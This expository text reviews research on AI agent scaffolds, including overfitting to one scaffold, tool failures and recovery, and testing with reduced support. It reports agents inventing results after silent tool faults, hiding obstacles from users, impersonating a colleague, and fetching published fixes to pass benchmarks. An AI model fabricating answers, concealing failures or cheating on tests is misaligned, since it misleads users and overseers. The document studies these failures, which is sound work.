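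Developers usually turn a language model into an agent in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a stronger model, the teacher, attempts many tasks inside a scaffold and the student learns to reproduce its actions. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, describe this procedure for coding agents. At each step t, the student receives the history h_t as the scaffold laid it out, and training raises the probability π of the teacher's next action a_t by minimising

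loss = −Σ log π(a_t | h_t)

An action is text that includes the tool's name, the names of its arguments and the markers around them. The student model gets no credit for an equivalent call in another format. Runs in the Orchard dataset average 47.5 turns, so 12,000 such runs contain about 570,000 turns, all in the format of whichever scaffold produced them. Cleaning the data probably strengthens the student's habit of using that format. Peng and colleagues discarded runs that called undefined tools or contained actions the scaffold couldn't read, so the training data contains few examples of a format error followed by a correction.

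The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. A call in the wrong format wastes a step and raises the chance of failure, so the model soon learns the right format. Some developers also penalise format errors directly. Every training attempt requires the model to know both how to repair a program and how to do so in this scaffold, so the reward cannot measure the two skills separately.

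Training inside one scaffold leads to overfitting, which means learning that fits the training conditions too closely to carry over to others. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), on a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes three kinds of overfitting to a scaffold.

Format overfitting makes a model dependent on one tool-call format, so more of the model's calls fail to parse in a scaffold that expects a different one.

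In context-structure overfitting, a model comes to depend on the order in which the scaffold arranges the history. A model trained with the latest test output always at the end of the prompt may do worse when the scaffold changes the order or replaces older messages with a summary.

In control-flow overfitting, the model comes to depend on the scaffold's rules about when to reflect and when to stop. For example, some scaffolds prompt the model to continue whenever it sends a message without a tool call. A model trained in one of them could send such a message halfway through a task in Codex, where it would end the run.

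Huang and colleagues do not measure the three kinds of dependence separately. They varied the scaffold during training to prevent them, but their main tests used Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds. Those tests therefore provide little evidence of how the model performs in a scaffold it was not trained in.

### The same training in two scaffolds

Peng and colleagues ran a more direct test. They collected about 12,000 successful runs by one teacher in mini-SWE-agent and about as many in OpenHands, which has a richer set of tools. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on each collection with the same settings, and tested both copies in both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

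| Training scaffold | Solved in mini-SWE-agent (%) | Solved in OpenHands (%) | Drop outside training scaffold (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 | 38.9 | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 | 25.5 | 0.52 |

Before any of this training, the model solved 22.0% of the problems in OpenHands. After fine-tuning in mini-SWE-agent, it solved 57.9% in that scaffold but did no better in OpenHands than the untrained model.

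Moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands cost one copy 38.9 points and gained the other 25.5, so the interaction between model and scaffold is

38.9 − (−25.5) = 64.4 percentage points.

The equivalent figure in *ShellBench* was 12.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, which come from different companies. The two copies here began with identical weights and differed only in their training runs.

Publicly released models can also depend on a particular scaffold. The coding model OpenSWE-32B had a reported score of 62.4%, but Peng and colleagues measured 54.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 3.6% in Kimi CLI, a scaffold absent from its training. Scale-SWE, with a reported 64.0% in OpenHands, wrote malformed tool calls in both mini-SWE-agent and Kimi CLI and got no valid score in either. Part of these losses could come from how Peng and colleagues connected the models to the new scaffolds, since they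 took the original scores from the developers' papers.

A modest amount of training in a second scaffold may prevent most of the loss. The main Orchard model learned from 107,185 runs, only 11% of which used OpenHands. After fine-tuning, it solved 64.3% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands. In Kimi CLI, which it had not seen, it solved 45.0%, a retention of 0.70. The main model also had about nine times as much training data as the two copies, so the second scaffold may not be the only reason for these results. If developers trained their models in several scaffolds, this helps explain why Liu and Han found such small gaps between scaffolds with models as shipped.

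### Changed tools in a familiar scaffold

A model can also fail when its scaffold stays in place and only the tools change. To test this in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as putting a plate on a coffee table.

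After training, the game's 13 tools were changed in two ways. The milder change renamed the tools and their arguments, so that "Go" became "NavigateTo". The stronger change also merged the tools into five. To go to a drawer, the model had to call "ReceptacleControl" and choose "navigate_to" as the action. In both cases the prompt described the new tools correctly.

Kim and colleagues also varied how much information the scaffold gave. The minimal version had one line about each tool. A middle version added a list of the currently valid tools after every step. The richest version also included when each tool works, how it combines with others, and what the model was carrying. Each model used the same version in training and in the test.

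With the minimal scaffold, the larger model handled the new names but not the merged tools. It completed 13.5% of the tasks with the merged tools before training, but only 2.7% after training with GRPO, a common algorithm.

A second algorithm, which assigns credit to individual steps, gave better scores with the original tools but did not remove the problem. The merged tools lowered the larger model's success rate by 47.8 points with the minimal scaffold, 45.2 with the middle one and 17.3 with the richest. In the minimal scaffold, 81.2% of the model's calls were invalid. Many used plausible names that had never existed, such as "GoToDiningTable". The model's calls still had the general style of the old ones, a verb followed by a place, and did not follow the correct description in its prompt.

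In the richest scaffold, 95.7% of calls had a valid format, and the model's success rate fell from an original 86.9% to 69.6%, a retention of 0.80. This may be because longer descriptions contain information worth reading throughout training, while a model can ignore a one-line description once it has memorised the call. The list of valid tools made little difference by itself.

Providing better support only after training worked much less well than training with it from the start. The larger model, when trained with GRPO in the minimal scaffold and tested in the richest one, scored 22.5 points lower than a model trained in the richest scaffold throughout. Extra training in the richest scaffold, using a fifth of the original budget, raised the smaller model's success rate from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below a model trained there from the start. An operator who replaces a lost scaffold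 with a better one may therefore see little benefit without retraining the model.

These models are far weaker than current agents, and ALFWorld is a simple environment. But Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated online shop, where changing the tools reduced one model's success rate from 54.7% to 33.5%.

### When training carries over

Other results are more encouraging. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the same model used in *Orchard*'s two-scaffold test. They trained it with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating a helpdesk ticket. One version trained only in a scaffold called ZeroClaw, and another trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table gives their success rates on the ClawEval benchmark.

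| Training scaffold | ZeroClaw (%) | OpenClaw (%) | Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training a model in ZeroClaw alone raised its scores by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex, two scaffolds not used in its training. Yu and colleagues conclude that training in just one scaffold generalises to others, but Peng and colleagues conclude from their own test that training in multiple scaffolds is necessary. Several researchers worked on both papers.

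The two results are closer than these conclusions suggest, because the papers use different comparisons. Yu and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one in the new scaffold. Peng and colleagues compare the trained model's scores in its old and new scaffolds. By the second comparison, the ZeroClaw model also does badly, with retention of 0.32 in OpenClaw and 0.37 in Codex, about the same as for the copy that moved from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands.

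Before training, the model already scored much lower in OpenClaw and Codex than in ZeroClaw, at 0.35 and 0.38 of its ZeroClaw score. Training in ZeroClaw raised all three scores by roughly similar proportions, so it did not create the gap. The two studies do disagree about how training in one scaffold changes performance in a new one. One found a drop of 3.0 points, and the other found gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points. Chance could explain some of this difference. The ClawEval percentages are consistent with 161 tasks attempted three times each, so the 3.3-point gain in OpenClaw amounts to about 16 more successes in 483 attempts.

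The scaffolds may also explain part of the difference. ZeroClaw is a lightweight version of OpenClaw, so the two probably share some conventions. That explanation works less well for Codex, where the gain was larger.

The type and amount of training may also matter. The ZeroClaw model learned from fewer than a thousand of a teacher's runs and then practised on 343 tasks of its own, whereas each copy in the two-scaffold test only imitated a teacher, over about 12,000 runs. Prolonged imitation may make a model more dependent on the format than practice through reinforcement learning does. But the models in ALFWorld learned entirely from such practice and still failed with merged tools, so it does not always prevent dependence. None of these studies varied only the type of training.

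A larger set of comparisons supports the view that training in one scaffold usually improves performance somewhat in others. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Bai, Song and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in one simple scaffold, then tested them in Claude Code, which the models had not seen. Across two training algorithms and three benchmarks, the trained models beat the untrained ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

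Even useful training can change which supports a model relies on. Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in ZeroClaw reduced the share of tool calls that went to the general command line from 22.6% to 13.9%, with more calls going to tools made for particular services. This probably improves results while those tools work. It may also give the model less practice with the command line, which it would need if one of those tools disappeared, though the study did not test this.

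### Training across many scaffolds

If a model overfits to whatever stays constant in training, varying the scaffold should help. Huang and colleagues did this for KAT-Coder-V2.5 by rewriting tool names, argument conventions, output formats and instructions without changing what the tools do. They also mixed simple scaffolds with complex products such as Codex and OpenClaw. They do not report results for a version trained without this variation.

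To test this idea, Bai and colleagues divided a scaffold into five components: instructions, tools, tool output, context management and workflow. Each component had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. For example, the tools could have their normal names, related names or meaningless names, and the last two versions also included fake tools that did nothing.

They trained on only 18. They wanted every pair of versions from two different components to appear equally often. With three versions per component, there are nine such pairs for any two components, so the number of scaffolds must be a multiple of nine. A mathematical bound for designs of this kind requires at least

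1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 scaffolds,

which makes 18 the smallest possible number. Each pair then appears twice. The model attempted each task in two similar scaffolds, so it met the same problem under slightly different conditions.

At test time, the researchers replaced the training scaffolds with 18 other combinations from the same set, or with Claude Code. The table shows success rates for the larger model, trained with GRPO, on a benchmark of general office and file tasks.

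| Training | Original scaffold (%) | 18 new combinations (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training across scaffolds lowered the score in the original scaffold by only 0.2 points and raised retention in new combinations of components from 0.80 to 0.98. This was a fairly mild test, because the model had already been trained on every version of every component. Claude Code was a harder test, and retention there rose only from 0.77 to 0.83, though the model trained on 18 scaffolds beat the one trained on a single scaffold in all 12 comparisons. Absolute performance was sometimes very low, with every model scoring below 19% on JobBench-Easy, a set of professional tasks.

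Training in one complex commercial-style product was less effective than training in a variety of simpler scaffolds. The larger model averaged 36.3% in Claude Code after reinforcement learning in OpenClaw alone, compared with 41.2% after training in the 18 simpler scaffolds.

Training on more scaffolds did not always help. With the same training budget, the smaller model did worse after training on all 243 scaffolds than on the balanced selection of 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. With so many scaffolds, the model may get too little practice in each one. Training on a random selection of 18 also produced worse results than training on the balanced selection.

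Mixing scaffolds without this kind of design can also reduce performance in the scaffold that matters most. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly in an original scaffold and partly in Claude Code, then tested it in the original. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, it averaged 46.7%, compared with 49.0% after training in the original alone. It also did slightly worse on a database benchmark and slightly better on a coding one. But in Yu and colleagues' study, adding two scaffolds raised the score in ZeroClaw by 2.5 points. An operator who expects to keep one scaffold may therefore lose little or no performance in it by training the model in others to protect against a change.

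### Temporary support during training

The other remedy is to give the model extra support during training, as a tutor would, and remove it before the test.

Huang and colleagues used temporary hints for tasks on which the model had failed every time. The hints described what to inspect or check without giving the solution, and about 20% of attempts with them succeeded. Training directly on these attempts could have taught the model to depend on the hints. The researchers therefore kept each working solution and generated a new record of how to reach it from the original task without the hint. They rejected records that leaked the hint or failed the task's tests. The model saw only hint-free records in this part of its training, so there was no hint to remove later. The report does not include the resulting success rate on these tasks.

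Zhang and colleagues used whole scaffolds as temporary support. They examined failures in the original scaffold and built many variants, each designed to fix a particular group of failures. The fixes often caused new failures on other tasks, so no variant was best for every task. For the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, choosing a suitable variant for each task raised average success on AppWorld from 31.9% to 45.4%. Removing the variants would therefore lower that model's average success by 13.5 percentage points.

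Their training method aims to make the variants unnecessary. The model first attempts a task several times in the original scaffold. GRPO learns from differences between attempts by giving each one a relative score

a = (r − r̄) / max(σ, ε)

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every r equals r̄, so every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing. In that case, the method selects several variants likely to help and lets the same model try once in each. If some of these attempts succeed, the model can learn from them.

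Zhang and colleagues tested the model in the original scaffold, without the variants. They report that it outperformed a model trained only in that scaffold, on all three of their benchmarks and at both sizes tested (4 and 9 billion parameters). It also depended less on the variants than it had before training, which suggests that it had learned some of the behaviour they supported. Extra practice may account for part of the gain, because repeating failed tasks in the original scaffold during training raised the smaller model's average on AppWorld from 49.0% to 51.9%.

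This test removes only the temporary additions and leaves the original scaffold in place, so passing the test does not show that the model could manage if one of its ordinary supports failed.

The usefulness of the variants also changed as the model learned. Some variants that helped an early version of the model harmed a later one, and their ranking by usefulness could reverse. An operator's measurement of how much a support contributes may therefore no longer hold after the developer retrains the model, even if the scaffold stays the same.

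## How a failed tool becomes a failed task or a false answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. Its tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message. The agent added these up and reported $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750. An error message might have led it to read the table another way or report the problem.

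### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a fault spoils each step of a task with probability f, and any unrepaired fault ruins the whole task. If faults are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For 50 steps:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.218

Lowering each step's reliability by two percentage points cuts the whole task's success rate from 60.5% to 21.8%, a retention of 0.36.

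An agent that recovers from a share r of its faults succeeds with probability

(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

With f = 3% and r = 2/3, 1% of steps stay spoiled, and the success rate returns to 60.5%. Recovering from two thirds of the faults therefore raises the success rate as much as cutting the fault rate from 3% to 1%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about 19 minutes.

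Real faults are rarely independent, because an outage tends to affect many calls in the same run. If the 3% of faulty steps all fell in 3% of runs, 97% of runs would have no faults, instead of the 21.8% expected if faults were independent.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 related subtasks involving web services. The models' pass rate on the longest chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's design, because an agent can often reach a chain's final goal without doing every subtask. Successful runs on one set of 20-subtask chains needed a median of only 14 calls.

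By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent errors as a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law, because long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. The formula shows why recovery matters, but it can't predict a particular system's success rate.

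### Whether the agent notices

An agent can rarely repair a fault it has not noticed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injected a fault into one tool call per run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced an error message. Another kind of fault changed the result without an error message, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60%. A fault counted as noticed if the agent's next message treated the result as a problem.

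Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the cases where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of silent faults may be coincidence.

These rates limit how much recovery can help in the 50-step example. If 3% of steps have a fault and the agent repairs every fault it notices, but no others, it completes 87.8% of tasks when the faults come with error messages and 53.7% when they are silent.

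Reasoning models recovered from faults no more often than ordinary models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 points less often, though they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on single tool calls, disturbing one stage of the call at a time to find which stage breaks most easily.

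| Disturbance | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 97.9 |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8 |
| The user's request | 77.3 |
| Running the tool | 68.8 |
| The returned result | 45.5 |

Every model did worst when the returned result was faulty. The success rate was 14.2% for the hardest kind of fault, which removed some of the evidence from the result. Some of these cases may have had no answer to find. A person who checked 60 of them could recover the answer at least partly in 68%, but in only 35% of the most severe ones. The scoring also requires the right answer, so an agent that reports missing evidence fails just like one that invents a result.

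Faults in two stages at once usually lowered success more than either fault alone. With severe faults, success averaged 20.0% across the combinations tested, compared with 29.2% for the more damaging fault of each pair alone.

### Retrying, switching or stopping

After noticing a fault, the agent has to choose a response that can work. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, added faults to existing benchmarks, mostly of customer service, and controlled which response would succeed. They defined three scenarios:

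- The original tool still works, so the agent can retry after a temporary fault.
- One tool stays blocked throughout the task, and the agent has to switch to another that does the same job.
- Every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

They used the impossible scenario only in training, because the benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping correctly.

They tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, with working tools and with faulty ones. Faulty tools lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 pairings of model and task group, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The largest drop was for the small model Qwen3-4B, which went from 71.9% to 25.2% on one group of retail tasks. The one exception was a 6-point gain on a group of only 50 tasks, which could easily be chance. A high score with working tools did little to prevent a drop. GLM-4.7, for example,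 completed 89.5% of telecom tasks with working tools and 68.4% with faulty ones.

This was a severe test, since each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per task. When Chen and colleagues lowered the chance to 5%, Qwen3-4B completed 53.2% of a set of retail tasks, compared with about 64% without faults.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond to faulty tools. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with at least one remaining way to reach the answer. The best of twelve models solved 51.3% of them. After the first failed call, the models called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases and gave up immediately in fewer than 12%. Retrying was common among both strong and weak models. In almost half of the failed runs, the agent kept making calls without recovering.

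On a sample of 200 tasks, tool faults lowered the success rates of five models by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. When a model failed, the researchers told it what was wrong with the tools and let it continue, which recovered 60% to 80% of the loss. Ten more rounds without this information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Most of the models could therefore fix the problem once told about it, but had not identified it themselves. The models received the explanation or the extra rounds only after a grader had found their answer wrong, a signal that a deployed agent usually lacks.

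### How the error message reaches the model

The same error can lead a model to act differently depending on where it appears in the prompt. Scaffolds normally report an error as the result of the tool call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that when a temporary error was reported this way, five of the first six models tested retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response.

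They then moved the error into a note in the user's part of the conversation and added a sentence advising the model what to do, such as retry or stop. For four of the six models, this worked better than putting the same advice in the tool result.

The first version of the note also deleted the failed call from the history, which made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop when an error could not be fixed. It correctly stopped in 95% of these cases with the ordinary error message but in only 2% with the note. Keeping the failed call and adding the note after it as a new message raised the rate to 100%.

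Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with failing tools, it raised the pass rate for visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors, so recognizing them more accurately might raise the pass rate further. The software had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks.

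In another test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, and it must have invented the contents. With the note, it reported the problem every time and wrote no file.

Advice to retry can be dangerous when a tool changes something in the world. A payment may go through even though the confirmation times out, and a retry would then send it again. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting such advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

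### When the agent invents a result

Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents present a wrong answer as fact after a fault. They gave four agents eight tools, including file access, a database and a web service, and 30 tasks with known answers. The faults were of nine types, from timeouts to incomplete data. Over 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents were correct in 45.6%, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and invented an answer in 17.3%.

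Whether agents invented an answer depended more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. When data came back incomplete, agents invented an answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system refused permission, they did so in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%. The 38.3% may be an underestimate, because the incomplete-data fault left the data unchanged in about a quarter of the runs where it occurred.

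After a persistent fault, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times invented an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This suggests that agents do not invent answers because of pressure to finish after many failed attempts. When the data was incomplete or malformed, the agents seldom repeated the call. They accepted the data immediately and built on it, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion".

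*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper divide with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main test, every tool call returned something unusable. When the result carried the status "error", the model never asserted a value or gave a false reason for declining. When the status was "ok" but a redaction marker replaced the value, it did one or the other in 45.3% of cases. That figure includes answers that only repeat the marker, which a person would probably spot but another program might not.

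Sethi and colleagues checked the standard instructions in nine widely used agent software packages and found no guidance on what the model should do when a tool fails. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents with obstacles such as broken or missing tools and found that all of them sometimes hid the problem, for instance by guessing or switching to another source without saying so.

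### Why a partial loss can be worse than a complete one

Agents often succeed less when they lose a tool completely than when it returns incomplete data. In the main experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents were correct in 39.5% of runs with incomplete data and only 6.6% of runs with refused permission. But incomplete data produced more than twice as many false answers, which an operator would miss by judging the severity of each fault only by its success rate.

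The two faults did not affect the same tools and tasks, so the researchers ran a second test that varied only the content of the faulty result. The last column shows how many of the agents' answers were false.

| Tool returned | Correct (%) | Invented (%) | Honest failure (%) | False answers among all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 | 46 |
| An empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 | 26 |
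| A refusal | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 21 |

Here the partial loss was worse in both respects. A refusal gives the agent a reason to look for the data elsewhere, and every task had another route to the answer. A truncated table gives the agent believable numbers and no such reason to look further. The agents answered about equally often in both cases, but nearly half of their answers from partial data were false.

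The advantage of a refusal depends on the agent having another way to get the information. If a tool is the only source, losing it completely makes the task impossible, but partial data may still be useful if the agent reports that it is incomplete.

Partial losses are also harder for operators to find. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a personal-assistant system in daily use. People discovered about 70% of its silent failures by reading the output, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents.

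### How an error spreads

One bad result can lead to many more in later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A language model traced the original fault in 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before any visible failure. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Most of these faults were the agents' bad decisions or fabrications, not broken tools. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show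 how often agents catch a mistake in time.

Returning the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Often the fault lay in the plan, which the agent would have repeated. A restart also can't undo changes outside the agent, such as the renamed account.

Sometimes the scaffold itself supplies the false answer. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one multi-agent system, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the scaffold then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

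### What improves recovery

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of helping Qwen3-4B recover. The first was to add a recovery memory to the prompt. It contains a list of which tools can replace one another, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often the agent recovers from each kind of error. The second was to train the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with faulty tools, while keeping the recovery memory in the prompt. The table shows results on 402 retail tasks not used in training.

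| Version | Working tools (%) | Faulty tools (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 44.2 |
| Recovery memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.1 |
| Both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 23.1 |

With faulty tools, the memory added 16.8 points, training added 6.3, and the two together added 20.7, but about half of the original drop remained.

The memory updated its estimates after each task using the benchmark's verdict, which a deployed system may not have. In a separate test without these updates, the memory still added 14.6 points, mostly from the list of substitutes and the fixed rules. It worked best for faults with clear signals, such as timeouts. When tools returned false information, the memory lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, though adding training raised the rate to 39.8%. The training did not reward stopping correctly,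 so it offers little evidence that the model learned when to give up.

Code outside the model can check tool results for silent faults. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) used ordinary code to learn rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the code adds a warning and a list of other tools that could help. This raised the average completion rate of four models on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1%. A warning without the list brought no gain. In ToolBench-X, by contrast, a description of the problem was often enough, perhaps because many of its faults need only a retry or a change of format.

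A simpler measure is to make the model state whether the tool worked. Sethi and colleagues required a line reading "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, which cut the rate of invented values and false excuses from 14.1% to 0.87%. Every tool result in this test was unusable, so the test can't show how often the extra line would make a model reject good data.

Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger second model to supervise the agent, along with code that compared its answers with the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the agent still invented an answer in 32.1% of the 324 runs with incomplete data. The supervisor started work only after a visible error, so it never intervened in 224 of those runs. The code was also little help, because a total calculated from half of a table matches the half that the tool returned.

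## How to test performance with reduced support

A team can look for such failures before deployment by damaging supports on purpose. Suppose its system answers questions about a company's suppliers and has five supports: web search, a store of company documents, a folder of notes from earlier sessions, a skill document on writing up answers, and a second model that checks each answer. The team wants to know how badly the system could perform if some of these supports failed.

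### Listing the supports and their failures

The team starts by listing each support and the ways it could fail. Besides tools, the list includes stored reasoning, retries and limits on reply length, which can matter as much as any tool. The team can probably find most of these supports by reading the scaffold's code and one complete prompt, exactly as the model receives it.

| Support | Removal | Degradation | Fault with no error message |
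|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Every call returns an error | Two results instead of ten | Pages are years out of date |
| Document store | Service refuses access | A third of the files are missing | An old contract replaces the current one |
| Saved notes | Folder is empty | Only the newest notes load | Notes describe another supplier |
| Skill document | File is missing | Second half is cut off | Guide describes last year's form |
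| Checking model | Answers go out unchecked | A cheaper model checks them | Checker approves everything |

Some supports fail together. If the document store and the notes folder use the same cloud service, one outage removes both, so the team should test removing them together early on. Other dependencies are harder to see. When Liu and Han cut their coding agents off from the web, OpenCode's file-search tools also stopped working, because OpenCode downloads the program behind them at first use. Liu and Han installed the program in advance to keep this from affecting their comparison. A team preparing for a real network failure should leave such dependencies in place during the test, because its users will have them.

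### Keeping everything else the same

The model, tasks, time limits and scoring rules should stay the same in every condition, but a team that rents its model can't fully control whether the model does. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used fixed agent versions and model names across hundreds of runs, but notes that a provider can still change the software and routing behind a model's name at any time. If the team tests full support on Monday and reduced support on Tuesday, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from such a change or from the missing support. Alternating runs between the two conditions exposes both to the same changes.

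The team also needs a rule for which failed attempts to exclude. Liu and Han excluded attempts that failed because their test equipment broke, but they scored attempts that ran out of time or steps, since a user would experience those as failures. In a test with reduced support, the team must also count failures caused by the faults it injects, and exclude only those caused by unplanned breakdowns of the test itself.

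Support may also raise the score by helping the agent cheat. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Among the attempts they compared, 96% of those that fetched the fix succeeded, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If web access had been removed in that test, any drop in the score would have partly reflected the loss of access to the published fixes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found rule-breaking in only 10 of 312 runs of their main experiment, but those ten included the seven highest scores.

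### A drop that came from the questions

Removing or replacing one part of a scaffold can change the task itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Each model answered 2,617 questions directly and in each of three scaffolds, giving 62,808 results.

Two of the scaffolds lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 72.8% to 65.5%. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, works on each in a separate call, and combines the results.

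Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 1,285 calls and found that at most 4% of the calls that worked on the parts included the options. The model was therefore reasoning about an open question, but the scoring still required it to choose a letter at the end.

Gringras then changed the scaffold to pass the options along, and tested five models on questions from the bias and truthfulness benchmarks. This recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss in the four models with substantial losses. Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers to 89.0% of the questions when asked directly, 75.0% in ordinary map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 82.2%, 67.7% and 73.5%, so most of its loss had some other cause, perhaps the splitting itself.

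The form of a question can affect results more than the scaffold does. On a matched set of bias questions, five models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time when they chose from listed answers and 99.2% of the time when they wrote their own. Many of these questions don't contain enough evidence for an answer, and a model writing freely could point this out. The 7.3-point drop is therefore relevant to a system that has to choose from a list, but it is poor evidence about one that answers in its own words.

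The supplier team could make a similar mistake if the grader requires the name of the source file but only the team's skill document tells the model to give it. Moving the instruction into the main prompt would fix this. The team should also compare the prompts that reach the model in each condition and read a sample of the failed answers. Gringras found this way that a 48-point gap in a related test came from a bug in the code that extracted the answers.

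### Running full support more than once

Before removing any support, the team should run the full system at least twice, because the difference between identical runs shows how much the score can vary by chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this variation by giving agents a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asking them to improve it. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

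The standard deviation between identical runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When the researchers compared two agents using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably telling which agent is better would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

A common approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is

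n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. With this many runs, a real difference of size δ will be statistically significant about four times in five. Halving δ requires four times as many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues for a 500-task coding benchmark, where detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. A large drop needs far fewer.

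### Comparing the same tasks

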